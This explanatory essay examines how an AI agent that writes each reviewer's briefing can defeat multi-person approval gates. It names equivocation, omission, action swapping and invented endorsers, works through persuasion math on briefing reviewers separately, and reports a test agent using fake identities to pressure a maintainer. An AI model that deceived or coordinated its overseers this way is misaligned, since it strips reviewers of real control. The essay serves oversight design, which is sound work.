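# Multi-person sign-off on AI actions when an intermediary shapes each reviewer's view

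## How multi-person sign-off works and how an intermediary can mislead it

Multi-person sign-off requires several people to approve an action before it can go ahead. Organisations use it for actions that are hard to undo, such as opening a vault, launching a missile or changing a live computer system. Any one person can be careless, bribed, coerced or deceived, and requiring several approvals keeps one such failure from being enough to authorise the action. Increasingly, the action awaiting approval comes from an AI agent, a program built on a language model that runs commands, edits files and sends messages on someone's behalf. Often the agent also writes the explanation that the approvers read.

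*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, traces the practice back at least to 1855, when a British railway company carried gold towards Paris in safes with two locks and kept the keys in different towns. Thieves stole the gold after an insider helped them make wax impressions of both keys. In 1983, the vault at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow needed two guards to open it. An accomplice on the staff told robbers which two, and they threatened both. Splitting a power between two people protects against the failure of one of them, but much less against a single attacker who can reach both.

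Computer security adopted the idea in the 1970s under the name "separation of privilege". Adam Shostack, in *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, quotes Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's classic statement that once two keys are in separate hands, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what they protect. For deception, that holds only if each lie reaches just one keyholder, and a party that briefs both can deceive both.

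### Counting approvals

Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its systems. The company keeps customer records in a production database, the live database that its website and staff depend on. Access rules determine which people and programs may read or alter which records, and the agent proposes changing those rules so that a reporting program can use the database. The change needs approval from three of five reviewers: a database administrator, a security engineer, a privacy lawyer, a product manager and an operations engineer. Few of them will read the change, a file of several hundred lines, so the agent writes each reviewer a briefing.

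This is a *k-of-n rule*, with k = 3 and n = 5. The action goes ahead if at least k of the n reviewers approve. When k equals n, the rule requires unanimity. Any set of reviewers large enough to authorise the action is a *quorum*, and the agent can choose from ten different trios here. The *gate* is the mechanism that counts the approvals and releases or blocks the action. It is usually ordinary software, and it registers only that a reviewer approved, not what she read or who wrote it.

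Cryptography can enforce the required number of approvals by splitting a key among the approvers. In 1979 Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* showed how to divide a secret key into n pieces so that any k of them restore it and k − 1 reveal nothing about it. For three of five, the method hides the key as the constant term of a random quadratic equation and gives each holder one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve, and therefore the key, while two leave every possible key equally likely. Shamir's example was a company that requires three executives to sign each cheque, so that a dishonest executive would need two accomplices to forge one. Someone who deceives the executives needs no accomplices, because honest executives who believe a false story will willingly hand over their pieces.

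Raising k also makes an action harder to authorise and easier to block, since any k reviewers can authorise it and any n − k + 1 can block it. With three of five, it takes three reviewers to do either, so the rule still works if two are away or two are corrupt. Requiring unanimity gives every reviewer a veto, which Shamir thought could paralyse a group.

The US government's catalogue of security controls includes a two-person rule for changes of this sort. myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization* requires two qualified people who can judge whether a proposed change correctly implements what the organisation approved. A companion control, myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, adds that organisations should consider rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Rotation is a sensible defence against two employees who plot together, but it does little against an intermediary that writes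 for whoever is on duty.

European law will soon require two approvals for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and those are fields in which such systems matter most. According to *Recital 73*, which explains the article, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and an automatic log of both checks can be a sufficient record.

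The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026 published on EUR-Lex, delays the duty for this class of system until 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Article 14(5) sets how many people must check the match and how competent they must be, but it does not prohibit both from checking it against a summary from the same system.

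### What one approval is worth

Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves a dangerous action with probability q, and suppose the reviewers err independently of one another. There are ten ways for exactly three of five to err, five ways for exactly four, and one way for all five, so a three-of-five gate lets the action through with probability

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵.

With q at 10%, a majority misses the danger only 0.9% of the time, a large improvement over a single reviewer. But if q is above 50%, a majority is more likely to miss the danger than a single reviewer is. Whether majority sign-off helps therefore depends on whether q for real reviewers is below 50%.

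In one study of permission prompts for a coding agent, most people approved a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace most of the permission prompts in the company's coding agent, and reported that users approve 97% of them. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so that rate doesn't show how often users catch dangerous ones. To test this, the company had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked it in 937 cases (89%), including 800 in which the tester had approved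 it. Testers caught 6 that the check had let through. The share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

The 13.6% figure may not apply directly to the five database reviewers. Anthropic published it in support of a change to its own product. The testers had no system of their own to lose, and a prompt in the middle of a coding session is a much smaller event than a formal request to change production access. According to the same announcement, users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits and 3% of single permission requests, so people seem to look harder when the question is bigger and rarer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. But the figure may also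 overstate how well reviewers who depend on an intermediary would do, because the testers saw the dangerous command itself, with nobody misdescribing it.

In a second experiment, reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) varied what reviewers saw. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each from an AI agent, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt and a short description, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The rate fell to 43.3% when the screen added the exact details of the command, and to 32.5% when it also added the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier events. A fourth screen arranged the same facts as the log around the consequence of the action, and the rate was 24.2%. This last drop may be due to chance (the 95% interval for the difference runs from 19.7 points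 better to 3.8 points worse). The overall fall from 55.0% is much larger, and most of it came from giving reviewers more information.

Putting these rates into the formula gives the following chances that a dangerous action gets through.

| Reviewers | One reviewer | Three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed careful reviewers | 10% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Hossain and colleagues, facts arranged by consequence | 24% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
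| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 55% | 59% | 5% |
| Anthropic, dangerous command in a coding session | 86% | 98% | 48% |

In the bottom row, a three-of-five gate stops about 2% of dangerous commands, while one tester alone stops 13.6%. Requiring unanimity raises this to 52% but also blocks more harmless requests. Participants with the best screen in the second experiment approved 85.8% of harmless requests, so five such people voting under unanimity would pass fewer than half of them. All these figures assume that reviewers err independently, but reviewers who rely on one source tend to err together. If all five always erred together, any gate would do exactly as well as a single reviewer. Unanimity would then lose its advantage in every row, and three of five would lose its advantage in the top two. In the bottom two rows, where three of five does worse than one reviewer,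 shared errors would make it equal to one reviewer. In the last row, it would then pass 86% of dangerous commands instead of 98%.

The error rate q depends heavily on what reviewers see, then, and in the database example the agent decides what they see.

### Fingerprints and signatures

Two cryptographic tools help people check what they have received. A *fingerprint*, or cryptographic hash, is a short code that a standard procedure computes from a text. The common procedure SHA-256 turns a text of any length into 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. Two reviewers can therefore compare 64 characters over the telephone to learn whether their briefings match word for word. A *digital signature* shows who issued a text. The signer produces it with a private key, and everyone else can check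 it with a matching public key. A *signed view* is a briefing that carries the intermediary's signature, so a reviewer can prove to others what the intermediary sent her. Some systems instead use a code that takes less computation and relies on one key shared by sender and receiver. A reviewer can't use this code to prove to outsiders what she was sent, because she could have produced it herself. Neither tool shows whether a briefing is true, since a false text can be fingerprinted and signed like any other.

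### Six ways in which views can go wrong

A reviewer's *view* is everything that anyone showed or told her about the action before she decided. The *intermediary* is whoever or whatever prepares or carries that material. Here it is the agent, but elsewhere it may be a summarising model, a dashboard or a member of staff. The remedy for a misleading view depends on the case, and a good first way to sort the cases is to ask what would happen if two reviewers compared their views.

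*Equivocation* means giving different reviewers conflicting accounts of the same thing. The security engineer dislikes permanent permissions, so the agent tells her in her briefing that the new permission expires after a day. The database administrator dislikes temporary ones, which tend to lapse in the middle of the night, so the agent tells him it is permanent. The same file cannot do both, so at least one briefing is false. If the two reviewers compare the passages on duration, they will see the conflict at once, and if the agent signed both briefings, they can prove it to the other three reviewers. Without signatures, a third party could not rule out that one of the two had altered the text.

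With a *common false view*, every reviewer receives the same false account. All five briefings state that the reporting program may only read records, while the file also permits it to delete them. Comparing the briefings does not reveal the error, because their texts and fingerprints match, and may make the reviewers more confident. To detect the error, someone has to check the file or other evidence that did not pass through the agent.

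A briefing can also mislead without containing a false sentence. In *selective omission*, the intermediary leaves out a fact that would have changed the reviewer's vote, for instance that the reporting program belongs to an outside contractor. If the intermediary leaves this fact out of all five briefings, the reviewers cannot recover it by comparing them. If only the security engineer's briefing lacks it, she will find it when she and any other reviewer go through their briefings together. Asking a colleague whether the change looked all right will not reveal the omission.

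*Honest tailoring* looks similar to misleading tailoring but is often good practice. The privacy lawyer gets a list of the personal data involved and the legal grounds for using it, and the database administrator gets the exact commands. Because their views differ, their fingerprints differ too, and a mechanical comparison raises a false alarm. One workable test of honesty is whether any reviewer would change her vote after reading all five briefings and the file. This test takes a lot of work because it requires the reading that tailoring was meant to save.

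The failure can also happen after the briefing. In a *mismatch between what reviewers see and what the gate executes*, all five reviewers read an accurate account of one file, and the agent then submits a different one. Comparing the reviewers' views doesn't reveal the mismatch, because the views agree and were accurate when the reviewers read them. Thieves exploited a mismatch of this kind when they robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) rule out this mismatch by requiring an approval to commit to exactly the action that executes. In practice, the reviewer's device signs the action's fingerprint, and the gate blocks any action with a different fingerprint.

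That settles which action the reviewers have approved, but they may still have misunderstood it. If the agent writes the text on the approval screen, then, as Kodathala and colleagues put it, "the human approves a description rather than an action". They call the remedy trusted rendering, in which code outside the agent's control produces the display directly from the action. In the database example, the binding fingerprint would stop the agent from swapping files after the third approval, and trusted rendering would put the permission to delete records on every reviewer's screen, whatever was in the briefings.

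The sixth kind is the *invented endorsement*. In the briefing, the agent claims that a senior colleague in platform security has already checked the change, but no such colleague exists. If the same name appears in every briefing, reviewers can't detect the lie by comparing them, and will discover it only if somebody tries to contact her. A false claim about a real reviewer is much easier to catch. If the agent tells the lawyer that the security engineer has approved, and tells the security engineer that the lawyer has, the two can discover both lies by talking to each other. Worse, an agent that can open accounts might invent voters as well as endorsers. A three-of-five rule assumes five distinct people, and a gate that counts accounts cannot check this by itself.

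This has already happened outside the laboratory, though with fake endorsers rather than fake voters. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent used several fake identities to press the project's human maintainer for approval, but the maintainer refused. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off the developer's misuse filters, and it has not established how far the agent was treating the exercise as fictional.

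The maintainer in that case was alert. Tony Garcia, a chief information and security officer interviewed in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, thinks that in a large organisation an unfamiliar name may be enough to get a request approved without scrutiny. But he considers overloaded reviewers a bigger threat than manipulated ones. Overload also makes manipulation easier, since a reviewer with dozens of requests in her queue is the least likely to look up a stranger's name.

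### Two true briefings that hide a risk

One case does not fit neatly under any of these headings. Suppose the agent's file lets the reporting program's account connect from outside the company's network and read the full customer table. The security engineer's briefing describes only the outside connections, so she approves, believing the account can still read only monthly totals. The database administrator's briefing describes only the customer table, so he approves, believing the account still works only from inside the building. The operations engineer, whose briefing covers server load, also approves. With all three approvals, the gate opens, and anyone who gets the account's password can now copy every customer record from anywhere in the world.

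Every sentence in the briefings was true. Each specialist would have refused on learning about both the outside connections and the customer table, but neither would refuse on learning about only one. A search for equivocation finds nothing, because it tests whether the briefings contradict each other, and they do not. The specialists would discover the risk only by reading both briefings as parts of a single description and working out what the whole change does. If they only check each other's briefing for mistakes, they may well miss it.

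The case is hard to distinguish from honest tailoring by the briefings alone. Each specialist got the part of the change in their field, and an agent with no intent to deceive could produce the same briefings by following an instruction to keep each one short and relevant. The fingerprints of the reviewers' views would differ in both cases, so a mismatch would not indicate deception. Signed views would show afterwards what each reviewer saw, when the change is already live.

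There is some evidence on how well people connect such pieces when they have all of them. Hossain and colleagues studied unsafe requests whose pieces were spread over time instead of across reviewers. In their leading example, a user permits an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, and some steps later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who does not connect it with the earlier copying. Participants who could see the complete log still approved 29 of 80 unsafe requests of this cumulative kind. Those using the screen that spelled out the combined consequence approved 22 of 80. Where the violation depended on a link across several steps, each group approved 7 of 30, though these subgroups are small and overlap.

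Those participants each had every relevant fact on one screen. The security engineer and the database administrator each have half, and no particular reason to suspect that the other half exists. The gap also occurs outside human review. The checklist in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) includes the question of whether any two individually permitted tools could together disclose more than a task requires, and whether anything limits the combination. It also includes the question of whether any authorisation depends on the model being truthful about its own intent. According to the checklist, these are the two questions that most deployments cannot yet answer satisfactorily. In the database example, the dangerous combination is in the file, nothing limits it, and the authorisation depends on the agent's truthfulness because the only description any reviewer has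 read came from the agent.

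## How much an intermediary gains by briefing reviewers separately

An agent that briefs five reviewers can send them all the same text or write each a different one. Economists have worked out how much a sender gains from separate messages, usually with politicians and voters in mind. Most of this work builds on Bayesian persuasion, a 2011 model by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. In this model, the sender must publicly commit in advance to a rule for what it will say in each situation. It can still gain a good deal, even though the receivers know what it wants and how often its messages mislead, and discount what they hear accordingly.

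### Two approvals out of three

Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020), in *Persuading Strategic Voters*, give the example of a government that needs two of three committee members to approve a ban on cars on certain days. The government wants the ban whether or not it would do more good than harm. Everyone starts out believing there is a 30% chance that it would do more good than harm, and each member approves if she thinks the chance is at least 50%.

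If the government stays silent, nobody approves. If it commissions honest research and publishes the result, the ban passes 30% of the time. To see how it can do better, imagine 100 such proposals, 30 good and 70 bad. The government could publicly recommend all 30 good ones and also 30 of the bad ones. A member who hears "approve" then knows that she is looking at one of 60 proposals, half of them good. In the notation of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

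P(good | "approve") = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%.

That is just enough, so all 60 pass. If the government recommended any more bad ones, her belief would fall below 50% and she would ignore the recommendation.

Suppose instead that three researchers report privately, one to each member, and each independently recommends a bad proposal with the same probability, 3/7. A bad proposal then passes only if at least two members receive a false recommendation, which happens about 39% of the time. The overall approval rate is about 58%, slightly worse for the government than with the public message.

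The government does much better if it coordinates the private messages:

| Who hears "approve" | Of 30 good proposals | Of 70 bad proposals |
|---|---|---|
| All three members | 30 | 0 |
| Members 1 and 2 only | 0 | 15 |
| Members 1 and 3 only | 0 | 15 |
| Members 2 and 3 only | 0 | 15 |
| Nobody | 0 | 25 |

Each member belongs to two of the three pairs, so she hears "approve" for 30 good proposals and 30 bad ones, exactly as with the public message. She still thinks a recommended proposal has a 50% chance of being good, and she still approves it. But 45 bad proposals now get two votes, and the approval rate rises to 75%. The government misleads each member as often as before, but for each of these bad proposals it now recommends approval only to the two members whose votes it needs.

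### The general formula

The same counting works for any committee of identical reviewers who take their own message at face value. Let p be the prior chance that a proposal is good, with p below one half, and let k of n approvals be enough. A reviewer follows "approve" only if it comes with good proposals at least as often as with bad ones. Good proposals are a share p of the total, so she tolerates false recommendations on a share of at most p. The n reviewers together tolerate np. Every bad proposal that passes uses up at least k false recommendations, so at most np/k can pass. Adding the good proposals gives an approval probability of

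p + np/k = p(1 + n/k), or 1 if that is smaller.

The intermediary reaches this limit by recommending good proposals to every reviewer and bad ones to a random set of k reviewers, as often as it can while reviewers still have reason to follow its recommendations. With a public message, each bad approval requires n false recommendations instead of k, and the probability of approval is only 2p.

If the five reviewers in the database example think a change has a 30% chance of being safe, private briefings get 80% of changes through a three-of-five gate, against 60% for a common briefing. Under unanimity the figure is 60% either way, because the agent has to persuade everyone. If three of seven reviewers must approve, private briefings get all changes through. Adding reviewers without raising the threshold therefore helps the agent, since it can spread its false recommendations among more people.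 The agent also gains from a larger committee when the threshold rises to stay at a simple majority. Private briefings then get 75% of changes through with three reviewers, 80% with five and 82.5% with seven, and the share approaches 90% as the committee grows.

The earlier calculation of how often reviewers err considered only reviewers who err independently and reviewers who all err together, so it left out errors coordinated by an intermediary. Under the agent's best private scheme, each reviewer wrongly approves 30 of 70 bad changes, or 43%. If five such reviewers erred independently, a three-of-five gate would pass 37% of bad changes, and if they always erred together it would pass 43%. The agent gets 71% through because it arranges for exactly three to err at a time. A gate with a coordinating intermediary can therefore approve considerably more bad changes than any one of its reviewers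 would.

Reviewers of a production change would surely want better than even odds before approving. If they insist on being 90% sure, each tolerates one false recommendation for every nine true ones. If 30 out of 100 changes are safe, a common briefing then gets about 3.3 unsafe ones approved, and private briefings get about 5.6 approved. The ratio is still n/k, here 5/3, but both numbers are far smaller than the 30 and 50 of the original example. Making reviewers more demanding achieves more here than making the agent send everyone the same briefing. If reviewers already believe that a routine change is safe enough, the agent doesn't need to persuade them and the formula doesn't apply.

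Giving one person a veto can remove the gain from private messages, as unanimity does. Kerman and Tenev (2024), in *Information design for weighted voting*, study committees whose members have different numbers of votes. For identical members who take messages at face value, they prove that a public message is the sender's best choice exactly when somebody has a veto. In their example, a chief executive needs four of seven shareholder votes for a takeover that shareholders think has a one-in-three chance of being profitable. When one shareholder has three votes and four others have one each, the chief executive can win approval with probability 11/12 by sending private messages. If one of the small shareholders sells to the large one, who then has four votes and can block anything, the probability drops to 2/3, the same as with a public message. By the counting argument, this happens because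 every bad approval now needs a false recommendation to the same person, and she will stop following recommendations if too many are false. In the database example, the company could require that the security engineer be one of the three who approve. That would also remove the agent's gain from private briefings. Only the engineer could block a change by herself, whereas under unanimity any reviewer could, but no change could go ahead while she was away.

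### When would my vote decide?

So far each reviewer has considered only her own message. A more careful reviewer also considers when she would be *pivotal*, meaning that her vote would decide the outcome. In the car example, suppose a member hears "approve" and the others follow their recommendations. If the ban is good, all three members hear "approve", and the other two votes are enough to pass it. If the ban is bad, only she and one other member hear "approve", and it passes only if both vote for it. Her vote therefore matters only when the ban is bad. She gets the right outcome half the time by approving and every time by refusing.

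Economists call this the swing voter's curse, a term from a 1996 paper by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. The government's scheme fails because all three members can reason this way. Kerman and colleagues therefore calculate what a sender can achieve when following the recommendation must be an equilibrium, meaning that no reviewer could do better by departing from it alone. The sender does best by recommending a bad proposal to k + 1 reviewers, one more than necessary, so that it passes even if one of them refuses. Nobody is ever pivotal, so the careful reviewer no longer has a reason to refuse. Each bad approval now requires k + 1 false recommendations, so for any rule short of unanimity the approval probability is p(1 + n/(k + 1)), again capped at 1.

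Under a three-of-five rule, the approval rate is 67.5%. The table gives the rate for several rules, all with a 30% prior and reviewers who approve at 50%.

| Rule | Same message to all | Private messages, taken at face value | Private messages, reviewers also ask when their vote decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| Three of five | 60% | 80% | 67.5% |
| Four of five | 60% | 67.5% | 60% |
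| Five of five | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Three of seven | 60% | 100% | 82.5% |
| Five of seven | 60% | 72% | 65% |

In the original two-of-three example, and also with four of five, the gain disappears because recruiting one more member than the rule requires means recruiting everyone. If reviewers think this carefully, a company could allow one absence and the agent would still gain nothing from private briefings.

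This protection is weaker than it looks, though. If nobody is pivotal, a reviewer has no reason to refuse, but she has no reason to look closely either. In a later version of the work, *Persuading Sincere and Strategic Voters*, Kerman, Herings and Karos (2023) note that in the sender's best equilibrium, all reviewers approve whatever message they receive. If each expects the other four to approve, one refusal changes nothing. They call this equilibrium "unappealing" and restrict attention to reviewers who vote according to their beliefs. That restriction is sensible for a theorem, but it may be too generous to assume that five busy people will vote this way when each thinks the others have read the file.

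An intermediary can also exploit a reviewer who considers when her vote would be decisive. Suppose a change needs three approvals from five reviewers. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the intermediary tells all five to approve, whether the change is good or bad. In the remaining case, it tells exactly three to approve if the change is good and nobody if it is bad. A reviewer told to approve knows that her vote is decisive only in that rare case, when the change is good. She and the others therefore follow the advice, and nearly every change passes. Chan, Li and Wang (2015), in *Discriminatory Persuasion*, describe a mixture of this kind. Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, likewise find that a sender who can coordinate its messages freely gets certain approval under any rule short of unanimity.

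A reviewer who judged the change by her message alone would not be fooled by this scheme, because "approve" leaves her only about 30% confident that the change is good. The 67.5% in the table applies to reviewers who approve only if two tests are met. First, the change must look good enough given the message, and second, approving must make sense in the cases where their vote counts. Reviewers who apply only the second test can end up worse off than reviewers who never considered it.

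Most people probably apply only the first. Kerman and Tenev list more than a dozen experiments and election studies in which people vote sincerely, without this strategic calculation. The studies cover elections and laboratory committees, but there is no obvious reason a database administrator with a queue of requests would be more strategic. When three of five reviewers must approve, 80% therefore seems a better guide than 67.5%.

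### Reviewers who are harder or easier to convince

Real reviewers differ in how much convincing they need. For example, a product manager who wants the new reports may need less than a security engineer. Chan and colleagues show that a sender can exploit such differences under majority rule, even if every reviewer considers when her vote would decide the outcome. They assume that the overall evidence must be stronger when the sender recommends approval to more reviewers, which rules out the trick with the rare honest case.

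To put numbers into their formula, suppose that only three people review the database changes and two must approve. The manager approves if she is 60% sure that a change is good, the administrator at 75% and the engineer at about 86%. Of 600 changes, half are good. With a common briefing, the agent does best to aim at the manager and the administrator. It recommends all 300 good changes and 100 bad ones, which makes the administrator exactly 75% sure. The manager is also 75% sure, when 60% would have done. Chan and colleagues describe the surplus as wasted evidence, and private briefings let the agent put it to use:

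| Who hears "approve" | Of 300 good changes | Of 300 bad changes |
|---|---|---|
| Manager and administrator | 180 | 100 |
| Administrator and engineer | 120 | 0 |
| Manager and engineer | 0 | 20 |
| Nobody | 0 | 180 |

The manager now hears "approve" for 180 good changes and 120 bad ones, so 60% of them are good. The administrator hears it for 300 good and 100 bad, still 75%, and the engineer for 120 good and 20 bad, about 86%. Each is just sure enough to approve, and 120 bad changes pass instead of 100. Whenever anyone hears "approve", exactly two people do, so their votes always decide the outcome and the swing voter's curse never arises.

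An intermediary gains modestly by briefing reviewers separately, and the gain depends on the reviewers not knowing who else is approving. If the manager learns that the engineer is the other approver, she knows the change is bad, because the agent pairs those two only for bad changes. Chan and colleagues point out that if reviewers freely share what they heard, private messages do no better than public ones. The gain also shrinks when the hardest reviewer is nearly impossible to convince, or when the two easiest to convince are much alike.

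The published version, *Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), uses a different set-up but also finds that private communication raises the chance of approval. Its voters suffer a personal loss if they support the action, and those who lose less are more likely to support it when it is the wrong choice. But the sender cannot guarantee approval if no voter, deciding alone, would have supported the action without persuasion.

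Requiring unanimous approval removes the advantage of private messages here too, because each reviewer's approval counts only if all the others approve, and she can reason as though they had. Bardhi and Guo show that when reviewers agree about what makes a change good and differ only in how sure they need to be, the sender does exactly as well as if it faced the strictest reviewer alone. With the three reviewers above, the sender must convince the engineer, and only 50 bad changes out of 300 pass.

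Bardhi and Guo also consider reviewers who care about different things, as a privacy lawyer and an operations engineer do. They compare a sender that may base its message to each reviewer on everything it knows with one that may use only what it knows about that reviewer's own concern. When approval must be unanimous, the restricted sender may divide the reviewers into as many as three groups. The strictest learn the full truth about their own concern, and others learn part of it. The most lenient are willing to rubber-stamp because their approval has no effect unless the strict reviewers also approve. Bardhi and Guo call the strict reviewers "information guards". A sender is sometimes willing to tell them the full truth because their approval makes the rest easier to persuade.

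When approval doesn't require unanimity, the same restriction prevents the sender from guaranteeing approval and leaves every reviewer better off. This is an argument for honest tailoring. If the lawyer's briefing may depend only on the privacy facts and the administrator's only on the load on the database, the agent has less room to choose whom to mislead about which change. The drawback is that nobody's briefing covers a danger that arises only from two parts of the change together, as in the earlier case of the outside connections and the customer table.

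### Seven reviewers whom no public message can win

The largest gap between private and public messages arises when reviewers' interests conflict. Castiglioni and Gatti (2020), in *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections*, construct a vote with seven voters, four of whom must approve. To apply this to the database, suppose a change will help one of three departments and harm the other two, and only the agent knows which one it will help. Each department has two reviewers. A reviewer gains half a point if the change helps her department and loses a full point otherwise, so she approves only if she is at least two-thirds sure that it will help her department. The seventh reviewer gains in every case.

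A common briefing never succeeds. At most one department can have a two-thirds chance of being the one that benefits, so at most two reviewers and the seventh will approve, which is one too few. With private briefings, the agent recommends approval to the two who benefit, to the seventh, and to one of the other four at random. A reviewer therefore hears "approve" every time her own department benefits and a quarter of the time when either of the other two does. When she hears it, the chance that her department benefits is 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or exactly two-thirds, so she approves. The change always passes, and it always harms four of the seven. Castiglioni and Gatti assume that voters consider only their own message, but their scheme would also work if voters considered when their vote is decisive, because exactly four people hear "approve" and all four votes are needed.

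Public messages can sometimes be enough even when voters' interests conflict. In a three-voter example from Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti's *Persuading Voters* (2019), a candidate holds one of three positions, each of which pleases a different voter. The voters mildly dislike the rival, so each will support the candidate given a 50% chance that the candidate holds the position that voter likes. The sender truthfully and publicly rules out one position. This leaves two voters with a 50% chance each, and their votes always elect the candidate. The seven-voter case differs because people there need to be surer. A single public belief can give two people 50% each but cannot give two departments two-thirds each. Alonso and Câmara, in *Persuading Voters*, find more generally that a politician limited to public messages can aim different messages at different winning coalitions, and that under simple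 majority rule this may leave most voters worse off.

Private schemes are also easier to find. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that a computer can efficiently find the best one for any k-of-n rule, but that finding even a rough approximation to the best public message is intractable in general, under standard complexity assumptions. This difference hardly matters with five reviewers, since the agent could solve either problem, but it would matter with an electorate.

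### If nobody can hold the intermediary to its rule

All these gains depend on the sender keeping to its announced rule. In the car example, the government has to withhold its recommendation from 25 of the 70 bad proposals, but it would much rather say "approve" for those too. If it does, members learn that "approve" is uninformative, their belief that a proposal is good goes back to 30%, and they refuse everything. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when making it neither harms nor commits the speaker.

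In *Going Public*, Du, Li and Xu (2026) study a committee whose chair cannot commit to honest reporting. The chair publicly chooses a test of the project, sees the result in private, and decides whether to propose the project. Proposing carries a small cost. The chair then sends messages to the members, and the project goes ahead if at least k of the n members accept. Du and colleagues prove that anything the chair can achieve with private messages can also be achieved with public ones. After deciding to propose, the chair wants as many votes as possible and so sends each member the message most likely to win that member's vote, regardless of the test result. The members expect this, so they learn nothing from the messages beyond the fact that there is a proposal.

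Public messages can even serve the chair better than private ones. In a version of the model where everyone's payoff rises or falls steadily with the unknown fact, Du and colleagues show that this can happen only if the chair has two "conflicting allies", members who each share some interest with the chair but would never accept on the same evidence. The security engineer, for example, dislikes permanent permissions and the administrator dislikes temporary ones. Suppose that the agent needs one more vote and wants the change in either form. If it can brief them separately, it will tell the engineer that the permission expires and the administrator that it doesn't, so neither has any reason to believe it. If it has to tell both the same thing, whatever it says wins one vote and loses the other, so it gains nothing by lying and they can believe it. Du and colleagues trace this trade-off between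 flexibility and credibility to a 1989 paper by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons. In that earlier setting, either private or public talk may be better because each listener makes a separate decision, whereas a shared vote shifts the advantage towards public messages.

The result assumes that the chair can commit to the test, though not to the report, and that some projects would hurt the chair too. A proposal from the chair is therefore some evidence in the project's favour. If an agent wanted every change approved, good or bad, and lost nothing by proposing them, its proposals would not provide even that evidence. Its reviewers should then refuse any change they would have refused without a briefing, however the agent briefs them.

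Commitment may also matter less in very large groups. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, study majority elections in which voters already have some information of their own. They find that someone who gives voters more information can bring about any outcome in some equilibrium, with "almost no commitment power". This is weak evidence about five reviewers, because the result concerns large elections and shows only that such an equilibrium exists.

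### Which assumption fits an AI agent

None of these economists studied AI agents, so this paragraph extrapolates from their models. An AI agent can come closer than a politician to committing to a rule for what it recommends. If the company freezes the model and its instructions, it can run the agent on several hundred past changes with known results and count how often the agent recommends a bad one. The reviewers then know the agent's rule, and the agent cannot depart from it in individual cases. These are the conditions under which private briefings raise approval from 60% to 80%. An awkward side effect of testing is that a measured record of being right half the time makes it reasonable for an undemanding reviewer to follow the agent.

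Cheap talk fits better if the supplier updates the model without notice, if the agent's instructions change from day to day, if nobody compares its briefings with what the changes did, or if the model recognises tests and reports more honestly in them than in use. In all these cases reviewers should treat a favourable briefing as no evidence, and the agent gains nothing by writing five different ones.

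Both models, however, assume that reviewers know how far to trust the agent. In practice, the greater danger is probably that reviewers will trust an untested agent because its briefings are fluent and the last forty changes went well. An agent that reviewers wrongly believe to be honest is not limited to 60% or 80%. It could get every change approved by giving all five reviewers the same false briefing, and would need separate briefings only where, as with the expiry date, no single story would satisfy enough of them.

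If a company does test its agent, it should examine all five briefings for each change together. Under both the common and private schemes, each reviewer hears "approve" for 30 good changes and 30 bad ones, so auditing any one reviewer's briefings can't distinguish the schemes. Comparing all five recommendations reveals the private scheme, because good changes get five "approve" recommendations and every change that gets exactly three is bad.

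## Byzantine agreement: how reviewers can settle on one account when some parties lie

Reviewers can catch an agent that tells them different stories by comparing their briefings, but only if they report those briefings truthfully. Suppose the agent tells the security engineer that the new permission expires after a day, and the database administrator then tells her he was told it was permanent. Either the agent lied to one of them or the administrator is lying now. He may be lying because he wants to block the change, or an intruder may control his account. Computer scientists have studied this problem in systems with faulty machines since about 1980, and they know exactly how many participants are needed to solve it.

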